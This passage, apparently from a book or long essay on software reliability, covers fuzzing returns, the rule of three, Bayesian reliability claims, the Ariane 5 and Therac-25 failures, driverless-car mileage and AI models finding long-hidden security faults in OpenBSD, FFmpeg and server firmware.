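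Böhme also used paths seen once or twice to estimate how many paths AFL could ever find, but this worked less well. The implied total was about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. Testers who stopped after a day, believing that AFL had covered 98 per cent of the paths, would have missed about 300.

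One difficulty is that AFL saves inputs that reach new parts of the program and mutates them, so its later inputs differ from its earlier ones. Ten minutes into one run, Böhme's method predicted that the share of program statements covered would rise from 70.5 to 71.7 per cent in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3 per cent. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) points out that the chance of finding a particular error can increase during such a run, and proposes estimates that allow for this.

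The Good-Turing estimate can also be much too high when testers count program elements instead of whole paths. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, imagine a program whose first 99 runs leave four elements that have been reached only once. The hundredth run enters a long, rarely used branch and raises that number to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Any run that reaches the end of the branch must pass through the rest of it, so its elements are not separate discoveries. Lee and Böhme therefore count the runs that contain at least one element reached only once. There are three, which gives an estimate of 0.03. In tests on eight real programs, their method had about a fifth of the usual error.

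### The rising cost of each discovery

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how much extra computing power helps by fuzzing almost 300 open-source programs for a total of more than four years of processor time. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer could find the same faults in half the time. But each doubling added only about the same number of new faults within a fixed time, so finding steadily more required exponentially more machines.

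Böhme and Falk simulated the larger numbers of machines by taking the records of ordinary runs and dividing the times by two, four, eight and so on, as if the fuzzer had worked that much faster and coordinating the machines took no time. Their results are therefore evidence about running time, and show that discoveries grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of inputs. The 1/*t* law predicts the same growth for faults found in use. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a separate seven-day experiment in which code coverage also grew this way.

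*UltraFuzz* (2020) describes a possible exception, a system that shares fuzzing work among machines and more than doubled its speed when the number of machines doubled. Its developers suggest that this might challenge Böhme and Falk's law. The speedup would reduce the machine time needed for each discovery, but it need not change the overall pattern. Even if doubling the machines always tripled the speed, discoveries that grow with the logarithm of the number of inputs would still grow only with the logarithm of the number of machines.

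Under this law, defenders who search first have some advantage. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing new in a month of fuzzing on 25,000 machines, then finds five critical bugs in a month on 2.5 million machines and repairs them. An attacker who ran the same fuzzer in the same way on 250 million machines could expect to find at most five other critical bugs in a month. This advantage depends on the attacker using the same fuzzer, since a different one may often generate inputs that Google's fuzzer almost never tried.

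## What a period without failures can prove

If debugging goes well, a system eventually runs for a long time without a failure. That record can support an upper limit on how often the system fails. The attendant's 3,000 correct parking fees supported a limit of one wrong fee in 1,000, and the same reasoning works for a record of any length.

### The rule of three

Suppose each run of a program fails with probability *p*, whatever happened in earlier runs. The probability that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. It falls to 5 per cent when *np* reaches about 3, the natural logarithm of 20. If *p* were higher than 3/*n*, a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Statisticians therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence:

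```
after n runs without failure:  p < 3 / n
```

For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, gives the example of a safety system that handles 4,602 demands without failing. An assessor can then be 99 per cent confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000.

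For a system that runs continuously, hours take the place of runs. Each tenfold improvement in the claim then needs ten times as much clean running, here at 95 per cent confidence:

| Claimed limit on failures | Clean hours needed | Time on one copy | Time on 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 18 weeks | 3 hours |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
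| 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

GE's XA/21 control system had run for three million hours without the failure that stopped the alarms in Ohio. By the rule of three, that record supported an upper limit of one such failure per million hours. But 100 utilities running the system around the clock accumulate 876,000 hours a year, so the record was compatible with nearly one failure a year among them.

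### When the rule applies

The rule assumes that future use will resemble the recorded use, that nobody changes the system, and that somebody notices every failure. A repair therefore restarts the count, as Littlewood recommended for safety-critical programs. If observers recognise only one failure in ten, the rule's limit applies only to failures they would recognise, and the limit for all failures is ten times higher, at 30/*n*. A million parking stays without a complaint are therefore no evidence about undercharging. Ladkin and Littlewood add in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015) that one failure can mask another, and that the record has to include masked failures too.

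Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object mainly to the assumption that every run has the same chance of failing. They imagine a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs. It works 65,535 times, which by the rule would limit failures to about one run in 22,000. On the next run, the counter wraps round to zero and the program fails. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day.

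Ladkin and Littlewood avoid the counter problem by counting everything between one reset and the next as a single run when a program keeps data between calls. The 65,535 calls are then only part of one run, so the rule gives no useful limit. Each demand can count as a separate run if the system returns to the same starting state afterwards, as some nuclear protection systems do. This way of counting also explains why a million copies that each run for an hour are poor evidence about one copy that runs for weeks. The Patriot missile system's timing error built up over days, so any number of short runs could have missed it. Counting longer runs does not solve the leap-year problem, because the record still omits a date that future use will include.

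### An even chance of lasting as long again

A 95 per cent confidence level describes how surprising the record would be if the system were worse than claimed, but the owner usually wants to know how likely the system is to keep working. Littlewood and Strigini answer that question with Bayes' theorem, which updates an observer's belief using the evidence.

They start with an observer who treats every failure rate as equally plausible. A system with rate *λ* has a probability of e^(−*λt*₀) of running for *t*₀ hours without failing, so after a clean record of that length the observer's belief in each rate shrinks in that proportion. Averaging over the remaining beliefs gives the chance of a further *t* clean hours:

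```
chance of t more hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)
```

When *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, but only a 10 per cent chance of running for another 9,000. This observer would have to see a billion hours without failure before expecting an even chance of another billion.

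Littlewood and Strigini concede that such an observer is unrealistic. Treating all rates as equally plausible means considering a million failures an hour as likely as one. But a period without failures soon rules out the very high rates, and the same calculation gives a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 3/*t*₀, which agrees with the rule of three. Other starting beliefs, unless very strong, give broadly similar answers.

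Observers who start out confident in a system can make much larger claims, but the test then contributes little. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer sees a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that it has an even chance of lasting a million. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have given it a 46 per cent chance before the test began.

### Where stronger belief could come from

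There are, in principle, good reasons for a strong starting belief, and Littlewood and Strigini examine several. One is the past success of the developers' methods. If a method has produced *n* satisfactory systems in *n* attempts, and the observer began with no opinion of it, the probability that the next system will be satisfactory is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore still leave an 8 per cent chance that the next system will be unsatisfactory. The calculation also assumes that the new system is like the old ones. Nobody has a good way to measure how similar two programs are, or can say how far experience with an automatic landing system applies to the computers that fly the rest of the journey.

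Engineers can also improve a trusted product in small steps, leaving each version in service long enough to build its own record. This works well if they understand how each part affects the whole, but a small change to a program can have large effects. A mathematical proof could justify stronger belief if it has no mistakes and its assumptions hold in the real world. Littlewood and Strigini find that combining such evidence helps, though not dramatically.

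Complex software can be extremely reliable. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met their limit of three minutes' downtime a year until the collapse of January 1990. But engineers learned this from operating many copies of the switches, and could not have established it before they went into service.

### One failure in a billion

The difficulty is greatest in aviation, where a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that at exactly that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in 30 years. The requirement is not excessive, because an aircraft has many critical systems.

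In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight is one in a billion. Its mean time to failure is ten billion hours, so testers running one copy would wait 1,141,550 years, on average, for a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, but Butler and Finelli say such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten. A convincing test would take even longer, because one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. By the rule of three, testers would need 30 billion hours without a failure, or 3.4 million years on one copy, to be 95 per cent confident that the system is this reliable.

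Butler and Finelli then asked whether a reliability growth model could shorten the wait. They used data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.077 per cent after the sixth. A straight line through the logarithms of these figures predicts the failure probability after each further repair. At ten inputs a second, the flight requirement is fewer than about three failures per 10¹⁵ inputs, which the line reaches after 23 repairs. But the testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

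Butler and Finelli's extrapolation from six points across eleven powers of ten is useless as a forecast, and they did not offer it as one. They assumed that the model would stay accurate over that whole range, which favours the growth method, and the required test was still far too long. This result matches the diminishing returns in Littlewood and Strigini's debugging record.

Systems that receive inputs rarely are a partial exception. If a system gets one input a month and testers can try one every tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure at the same required level of reliability is 16 days. A flight-control computer reads its sensors at least ten times a second, so testing it at that rate saves no time.

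### The case for measuring modest reliability

Many systems can be allowed to fail much more often than once in a billion. For example, the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England originally had to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Bishop and colleagues report that nuclear experts in the early 1990s could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. Regulators accepted the software based on evidence about how it was developed and analysis of its code. Extensive testing under realistic conditions later supported the revised figure with high confidence.

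*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) shows why engineers need figures for software failure rates. Suppose an accident happens if a mechanical part breaks, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The part has a failure rate of one in 100,000, and the backup has a rate of one in 100. If engineers assume that the program practically never fails, they will spend their money on the part. But if the program also fails at a rate of one in 100, independently of its backup, the two fail together at a rate of one in 10,000, so they are ten times as likely as the part to cause the accident.

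For 99 per cent confidence that a program's failure probability is below one in a million, testers need about 4.6 million tests without a failure. Ashmore's test equipment could run and check 320 cases a second on each processor core, so a computer with 32 cores could complete them in under eight minutes. Most of the time went on checking the answers, since the program alone could handle about a million cases a second. For a program that has to run in real time, showing a rate below one failure per million hours would take 4.6 million hours of testing, which Ashmore considers barely plausible.

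Littlewood and Strigini later denied, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can establish. The limit depends on the system and on how long its testers can run it without a failure. As computers make tests cheaper, other doubts matter more, such as whether the simulated environment is realistic and whether the test oracle correctly identifies failures. If an assessor is only 95 per cent sure that the tests were sound, billions more tests of the same kind will not remove the remaining doubt.

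### The claim that no fault exists

Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, calls a program perfect if it will never fail in a particular operating environment. The *probability of perfection* is an assessor's probability that the program contains no fault that would cause such a failure.

Suppose an assessor thinks a program is equally likely to be perfect or to fail, on average, once in a million runs. The program then runs 100,000 times without failing. A perfect program was certain to do this, but the faulty one had a 90.5 per cent chance of doing it too. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the program is perfect rises only from 0.5 to 1/(1 + 0.905), or 0.525. After a million runs without failure, the faulty program's chance of such a record falls to 36.8 per cent, and the probability of perfection rises to 0.73.

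Ten million clean runs would practically settle which of those two possibilities is true. But if the alternative to a perfect program is one that fails once in a billion runs, the same ten million runs raise the probability of perfection only from 0.5 to 0.5025. However many clean runs are recorded, the program could still have a fault too rare to have appeared in them.

Belief that a program is perfect is still useful, because much of the evidence that software engineers collect concerns perfection. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini note that good practice consists largely of avoiding faults, removing them and proving their absence. These practices give no direct reason to believe in a particular failure rate, such as one in 10,000. A perfect program would also never fail, so if an assessor is 99 per cent sure that a program is perfect, the chance that it ever fails is at most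 1 per cent, however long people use it. To give the same assurance for a fleet that will run for a billion hours, a failure rate would have to be as low as one per 100 billion hours.

### Using an expert's belief cautiously

Many experts could make one statement about a system's failure rate, such as "I am 99 per cent sure that this system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000," but few could give a probability for every possible rate. In 2011, Bishop and colleagues set out *conservative Bayesian inference*, a method for finding the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with such a statement.

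Suppose an expert is 99 per cent sure, before any tests, that a system fails on at most one demand in 2,000. In the worst case, the system fails on exactly one demand in 2,000 if the expert is right, and on every demand if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then 0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.010495, or about one in 95, and nearly all of it comes from the expert's 1 per cent doubt. To claim one in 1,000 in this way, an expert would need to be 99.91 per cent sure that the true figure was below one in 10,000.

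A few clean tests make a large difference, because a system that always fails cannot pass even one. After 50 clean demands, the worst case is that the 1 per cent probability was assigned to a system that fails about one time in 50. Such a system would probably have failed by then, so it is now much less likely, and the chance of failure on the next demand drops to 0.000573, or about one in 1,750. More tests bring this chance closer to one in 2,000 but never below it, because the expert has not said how much better than that the system might be.

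The expert can make a stronger claim if she allows that the system may be perfect. If she gives that a 50 per cent chance, then after 10,000 demands without a failure, the method puts the chance of failure on the next demand at no more than about one in 300,000. It puts the probability that the system is perfect at 99.3 per cent.

That second figure is less cautious than it looks. Bishop and colleagues warn that an assumption cautious for one measure may not be cautious for another, and Zhao shows how much this matters when estimating the probability of perfection. A system that fails extremely rarely is the hardest to distinguish from a perfect one. If the expert assigns all her belief in small but non-zero failure probabilities to such systems, 10,000 demands without a failure raise her probability of perfection only from 50 to 50.5 per cent, and no number of further failure-free demands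 would raise it higher.

Zhao gets a less discouraging result by assuming that the expert's beliefs about an imperfect program's failure rate follow a smooth curve from a standard family. In one example, 100,000 demands without a failure then raise the probability of perfection from 50 to 96 per cent. But Zhao accepts that a regulator might reasonably reject this assumption. A clean record is much stronger evidence for a limit on the failure rate than for perfection, because the conclusion about the failure rate depends far less on what the expert believed about extremely rare failures.

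### "Proven in use"

Manufacturers sometimes argue that a program is safe enough for a new product because it has run for a long time elsewhere. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, covers such claims in an annex. The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. At level 3, a function that runs continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per ten million hours. The rule of three would require 30 million hours without a dangerous failure for 95 per cent confidence. The annex's table, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce it, gives 300 million, enough for the strictest end of level 3.

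Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical case in which a client has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to use the system at level 3. They object that the client has counted hours, but each separate run lasts from start-up to shut-down. Each run is a long sequence of inputs with its own timing, and probably no two are the same. The Linux kernel even carries some of its working memory over from one run to the next to use as a source of random numbers.

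They also insist that each input must occur as often in the new use as it did in the old one. Their example is a program that switches to a maintenance mode when it receives a certain combination of inputs. Logs from ordinary operation would not contain that combination. If it occurs now and then in the new product, the program will stop doing its job, however long the old record was.

Ladkin and Littlewood go too far when they say that exactly the same inputs must occur again. If the pattern of stays is the same, the attendant's 3,000 fees are good evidence about later drivers, even if none of them arrives and leaves at the same minutes as an earlier one. But Ladkin and Littlewood's example does show that the pattern can change very little. If one input in 10,000 comes from a situation absent from the old record, the program could fail on all of those inputs, so the record cannot support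 a limit on the failure rate below one in 10,000. With even a tiny difference in use, the record could not support a claim of one failure in ten million inputs.

Aviation regulators, by contrast, set no numerical reliability requirement for software. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, omits one because the people who wrote it had no confidence in the available methods of prediction. Daniels and Tudor prefer this approach. They point out that in nearly 30 years, investigators had not attributed the loss of any passenger jet in service to software that was developed under DO-178C or its predecessor and failed to meet its requirements.

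That argument is an inference from failure-free use. If an average of 15,000 jets with such software each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they flew 1.35 billion hours in total, and the rule of three limits losses of this kind to about one per 450 million hours. This record combines many different programs, so it cannot establish that a new one is equally good. It also excludes cases in which software meets its requirements but the requirements are dangerous. Daniels and Tudor put the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 in that category, because the flight-control software followed its requirements when it pushed the aircraft's noses down.

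### How many miles a driverless car needs

Rare harms take much longer to test for than common ones, as driverless cars show. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock compared these cars with American drivers, who were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, because the fleet would have to be involved in nearly 100 deaths.

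Injuries are much more common, at about 77 reported per 100 million miles in the same report, so a fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without one. In practice, a fleet that drives that far will have some crashes, and researchers compare its crash rate with that of human drivers.

In 2025 Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, published a comparison of its cars' crashes with those expected from human drivers in the same areas. Over the 56.7 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by January of that year, Waymo's researchers found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than expected, and 85 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or worse. That distance is enough to measure injuries well. It is also enough to detect a large difference in serious injuries, though with a wide margin of error.

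A distance of 56.7 million miles is too short to compare a fleet's death rate with that of human drivers. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would be involved in about 0.6 deaths over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 54 per cent chance of covering it without a death, so a record free of deaths would be only weak evidence that the fleet was safer. A single death would raise the distance needed to show with 95 per cent confidence that the fleet is no more dangerous than human drivers from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

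Fewer injuries give some reason to expect fewer deaths, since many of the same mistakes cause both. But a fault that appears only in a rare and deadly situation could barely change the injury figures. Waymo also keeps updating its software and expanding into new areas, so the total mileage covers a changing mix of streets, and the latest version has driven only some of those miles.

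## How new uses and new search methods expose old faults

A fault that never mattered in one operational profile can cause a failure on the first day of another. This happened to the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. In the 1980s, a fault that had only blown fuses on the Therac-20 radiotherapy machine killed patients on its successor, the Therac-25.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 37 seconds after ignition, broke up and exploded. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the explosion to software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

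Ariane 5 measured its movements with practically the same inertial reference system as Ariane 4, particularly in its software. One part of the program aligned the instruments before lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Arianes, this let engineers restart a countdown quickly after a late hold, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

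The alignment program converted a number that depended on horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, whose maximum value is 32,767. Ariane 4's trajectory kept the number below that limit for as long as the program ran. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the number exceeded the limit. The computer running the program stopped, as its specification required after any such error. The designers had random hardware failures in mind, which a backup can cover, but this backup ran the same software and had stopped a twentieth of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

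The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because the computer had a workload limit and they believed that these values were either physically limited or far below the maximum. That was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4. The project's partners then agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the system's specification, so nobody tested the software with that trajectory. When engineers simulated complete flights, they used a model of the inertial system instead of the real one, partly because they considered the real one already fully qualified.

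The failure rate from this fault was zero on Ariane 4's trajectories, so a thousand more successful flights would not have exposed it. If the software had no other fault, it was perfect in Zhao's sense on Ariane 4. It would have failed on every flight that followed Ariane 5's trajectory.

Lions concluded that a ground test with simulated signals from the predicted flight would have exposed the fault, and investigators later reproduced the failure this way, so the accident does not illustrate a limit of testing itself. The engineers saw no reason to run that test because they treated the software as correct until shown to be faulty. Lions recommended that they assume software is faulty until it is shown to be correct. He also wanted engineers to list every assumption that flight software makes about the values it receives and check each one against the equipment's limits.

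### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. Only eleven machines were in use, five in the United States and six in Canada.

The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had reused code from two older models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. Both were versions of machines that could work without a computer, and they kept the original hardware interlocks, which physically prevent dangerous operations. For the Therac-25, AECL chose not to duplicate all of these interlocks and relied more on software.

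Two patients in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses in March and April 1986 because of a race condition. After an operator typed in a prescription, the machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets. If she went back and finished changing the type of treatment within those eight seconds, the screen showed the change but part of the program did not register it, leaving the machine set partly for one treatment and partly for another. Only someone who had entered many prescriptions was likely to type that fast. The hospital's physicist needed practice before he could reproduce the failure, and an AECL engineer could not do so until the physicist told him to hurry.

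The Therac-20 contained the same fault. Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 tripped fuses and breakers whenever a new class of students began to use it. This might happen three times a week and then not again for months. After hearing about Tyler, he experimented and found that the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions triggered the fault. It did no harm on the Therac-20 because a separate circuit kept the beam from turning on.

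The Therac-20's safety record therefore depended on both the software and the circuit. The software had been failing for years, but users saw only a blown fuse and had no reason to suspect a software fault. When AECL reused the routines without the circuit, the same failure released the beam.

AECL's March 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that simulator tests and field use had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, with no justification. The company's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but when questioned he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if the software had run all those hours without a failure, the rule of three would have put the upper limit on its failure rate no lower than one per 900 hours.

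After the second Tyler accident, the manufacturer, AECL, told clinics to remove the cap from the key that moved the cursor back and hold its contacts open with electrical tape. Nine months later, a patient in Yakima, Washington, received an overdose in an accident that investigators could not reproduce. AECL recalled the machines in 1987 and added hardware safeguards against software errors.

Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the system in which software is used, and that heavy use elsewhere does not guarantee it. They add that rewriting software to get a clean, simple design may often be safer than reusing it. The Ariane 5 failure supports their conclusion about safety better than their argument for rewriting. A new program would have had new faults and no record of use, whereas switching off the existing alignment program at lift-off, as Lions later recommended, would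 have saved the rocket.

### Attackers choose the rare input

Attackers also change the operational profile, and they can choose the change that causes the most failures. Suppose a local resident discovers that the supermarket's car park charges nothing for a stay of exactly 24 hours, and tells her neighbours. If 60 of the 600 drivers a day then time their stays to park for free, the failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in ten. The attendant's 3,000 correct fees were good evidence only about drivers who did not know about the fault.

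The change can be far more extreme. Suppose one input in 10¹⁸ crashes a server that receives a million inputs a second. If inputs arrive at random, the server will crash about once in 32,000 years. An attacker who works out the right input can crash it today, and again as soon as it restarts. She can also crash every other server running the program at once, which would almost never happen by chance. The estimate of one crash in 32,000 years may be accurate, but it doesn't measure how much work an attacker needs to find the input.

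Defenders can still reason from experience if they count hours of search instead of hours of use. If skilled people have searched a program for years and now find very little, someone who searches the same way will probably find little too. But, as with Böhme and Falk's fuzzers, those years are weak evidence about what a different method will find.

### What AI models found in old code

In 2026, AI models that read source code became a new method of finding old faults. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) describe using the company's language model, Claude Mythos Preview, to look for security faults. They put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. In a typical run, the model read the code, guessed where a fault might be, ran the program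 to check, and then reported a fault or concluded there was none. The researchers gave each copy of the model a different file, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain a fault. They used another copy to discard reports of trivial problems.

The oldest fault they describe was in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. It dates from 1998, when the developers added a way for one computer to tell another exactly which parts of a transmission had arrived. The code did not check one of the numbers in these messages. This is normally harmless, because the number can cause a crash only if it meets two conditions that seem contradictory. But OpenBSD compared the numbers using 32-bit arithmetic, which gives wrong answers when they are extremely far apart, much as 32-bit addition did in Java's binary search. Genuine traffic never contains numbers that far apart,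 so 27 years of ordinary use could not reveal the fault, but someone could crash the machine remotely by sending such numbers deliberately.

Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and found several dozen other problems. The run that found this fault cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

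The model also found a fault in FFmpeg, a library that browsers, phones and streaming services use to decode video. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table showing which slice each part of the picture belongs to. The table holds 16-bit numbers, and one of them also marks "no slice here". Real videos have a handful of slices per frame, so no slice number equals the marker. In a frame with tens of thousands of slices, one slice's number does equal it, and the program writes outside its memory and crashes. The marker goes back to 2003 but was harmless until programmers reorganised the surrounding code in 2010. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found other faults. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the slice fault critical, because they think it would be hard to use for anything worse than a crash.

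FFmpeg is among the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world. According to Anthropic, automated tools had run the faulty line five million times (reported in PiunikaWeb, 2026). By the rule of three, five million runs without a failure would limit the failure rate to about one in 1.7 million, but only for the kind of videos the tools generated. A fuzzer that makes random changes to sample videos is very unlikely to build a frame with so many slices, so it can cover the line completely while trying only small slice numbers.

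Someone reading the code can notice that the slice counter can hold larger numbers than the table can, then work out what kind of video would make the difference matter, without having to come across such a frame by luck. This uses the program's structure, as Dijkstra recommended, but only to look for mistakes, not to demonstrate that there are none.

People outside Anthropic have confirmed some of these finds. FFmpeg thanked the company for sending working patches. Mauro Eldritch, a volunteer who contributes to OpenBSD and the related system FreeBSD, told El Observador's *Nadie las había visto* that the faults were real, that nobody had seen them before, and that they involved ultra-specific uses. Anthropic's models have also found old faults in Linux. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports a talk in which Carlini said he had now found several serious memory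 faults in the Linux kernel, of a kind he had never found before.

Another old fault affects the firmware that starts up most of the world's servers. IlSoftware.it's *Secure Boot, Google e Anthropic scoprono una falla UEFI* dates it to April 2008 and places it in EDK II, free code on which many manufacturers base their firmware. The fault is in how a server handles certain network messages while loading its operating system over a network. Google found it with a procedure based on its Gemini models, then confirmed it in a laboratory. Anthropic found it independently with an unreleased model, which worked from the source code and also drafted a repair for researchers to check. The affected package had been without a designated maintainer since 2023, so it had probably received much less recent attention than FFmpeg.

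The researchers had planned to keep the firmware fault private until January 2027. TechRadar's *Most data centers and servers on the planet could be vulnerable* reports that the company AMI published a description and a fix before then. Each manufacturer still has to adapt the fix to its own products and persuade customers to install it, which could take months.

The OpenBSD and FFmpeg faults would hardly ever cause a failure in ordinary use, so repairing them makes almost no difference to how often these programs fail for honest users. OpenBSD rarely crashed before the discovery and rarely crashes now, but for 27 years a stranger could have crashed it at will.

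### How many of the reports are real

The published error rates look very different because they apply to different stages of the search. Anthropic, which gives the largest counts, defines a "candidate" in *About this dashboard* (2026) as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that the models produced, before anyone had checked it. It reports 37,966 candidates by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009, or 94.2 per cent, to be real.

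That percentage probably does not apply to the other 31,590 candidates. Anthropic prioritises the findings that look most serious, and those may also have the clearest evidence. The 94.2 per cent also includes faults already reported, and faults that maintainers are unlikely to repair because attackers cannot normally reach the affected code. Anthropic had sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without an independent check, and warns that some may be false alarms.

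Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026) describes the security company Forescout's search of ten programs that connect industrial equipment, medical devices and other products to networks. Conventional scanners flagged suspicious code using 32 rules based on earlier investigations, and Claude models examined whether an attacker could reach it. This produced 312 candidate faults. Testing and review confirmed 99 of them, of which 66 were new.

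The analysis took about ten hours and the validation about 80. Running the models cost between $1,200 and $2,300, or $18 to $35 per new fault, excluding the work of building the system. A similar investigation in 2020 and 2021 took about nine months of manual code analysis.

Memory faults are the easiest to confirm, because the program crashes or a tool detects that it has gone outside its memory. When an older Claude model reported 112 bugs in Firefox, every one was genuine. Carlini and colleagues say this is one reason they concentrated on memory faults. Forescout's system was also better at finding memory errors than mistakes of logic or design. We can therefore learn little from the published finds about faults like the one in the car park program, which never crashes. A model might well notice that the program does not read the date, but someone who knows the supermarket's prices would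 have to decide whether that is a mistake.

Some critics doubt that the models discover as much as their makers claim. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model cannot have remembered a fault that nobody knew about. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* disputes this for a 17-year-old fault in FreeBSD. FreeBSD's code and MIT's came from the same project, and MIT corrected the fault in its version in 2007. The post argues that Mythos Preview had the correction in its training data and merely retrieved it. It adds that the company AISLE reproduced the detection in all eight cases, which suggests that finding this fault did not require Anthropic's newest model.

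The 2007 correction weakens the argument that the model must have found the fault by reasoning, although even if the correction was in the training data, that would not prove the model relied on it. Either way, the fault was real and stayed in FreeBSD for more than 17 years after someone else published the correction, which is strong evidence of how much human review can miss.

### Are the old faults running out?

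Forescout's results allow a rough estimate of how many faults remain. The system rediscovered 33 of the 82 faults that were already known, or 40 per cent. If it found the same share of the unknown faults, the 66 new ones it found imply a total of about 164 in the ten programs, of which 98 would still be undiscovered.

Ecologists use the same arithmetic to estimate the number of fish in a lake from the number of marked fish they catch again. It works only if marked fish are as easy to catch as the others, and known faults are probably easier to find than unknown ones. Forescout had written its scanning rules using records from earlier investigations, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of the known faults. If the known faults were easier to find, the system found less than 40 per cent of the unknown ones, and more than 98 remain.

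Microsoft (2026) reports much better results for its own system, in which more than 100 specialised AI agents search for faults, debate them and try to prove them. The system found all 21 faults that testers had planted in a private program, with no false alarms. It also found 96 per cent of the cases that Microsoft had confirmed over five years in one component of Windows, and all of those in another. As Carlini and colleagues note, a model may have memorised faults that are already public, which weakens the evidence from the historical cases. The planted faults avoid that problem, but testers may plant faults that are easier to find than those that survive years of use.

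The number of faults found is still rising in two of the most heavily searched products, although it should fall if the supply of old faults were running low. Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* describes a graph by the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman that shows around 500 vulnerabilities found in each version of the kernel until version 7.0, when the number jumped to about 1,200. By version 7.2 it was nearly 2,000. In June 2026, Microsoft released patches for 360 browser vulnerabilities, ten times the recent norm according to Adam Barnett of the security company Rapid7 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Record quotes a Microsoft executive who expects the company's monthly releases to keep growing.

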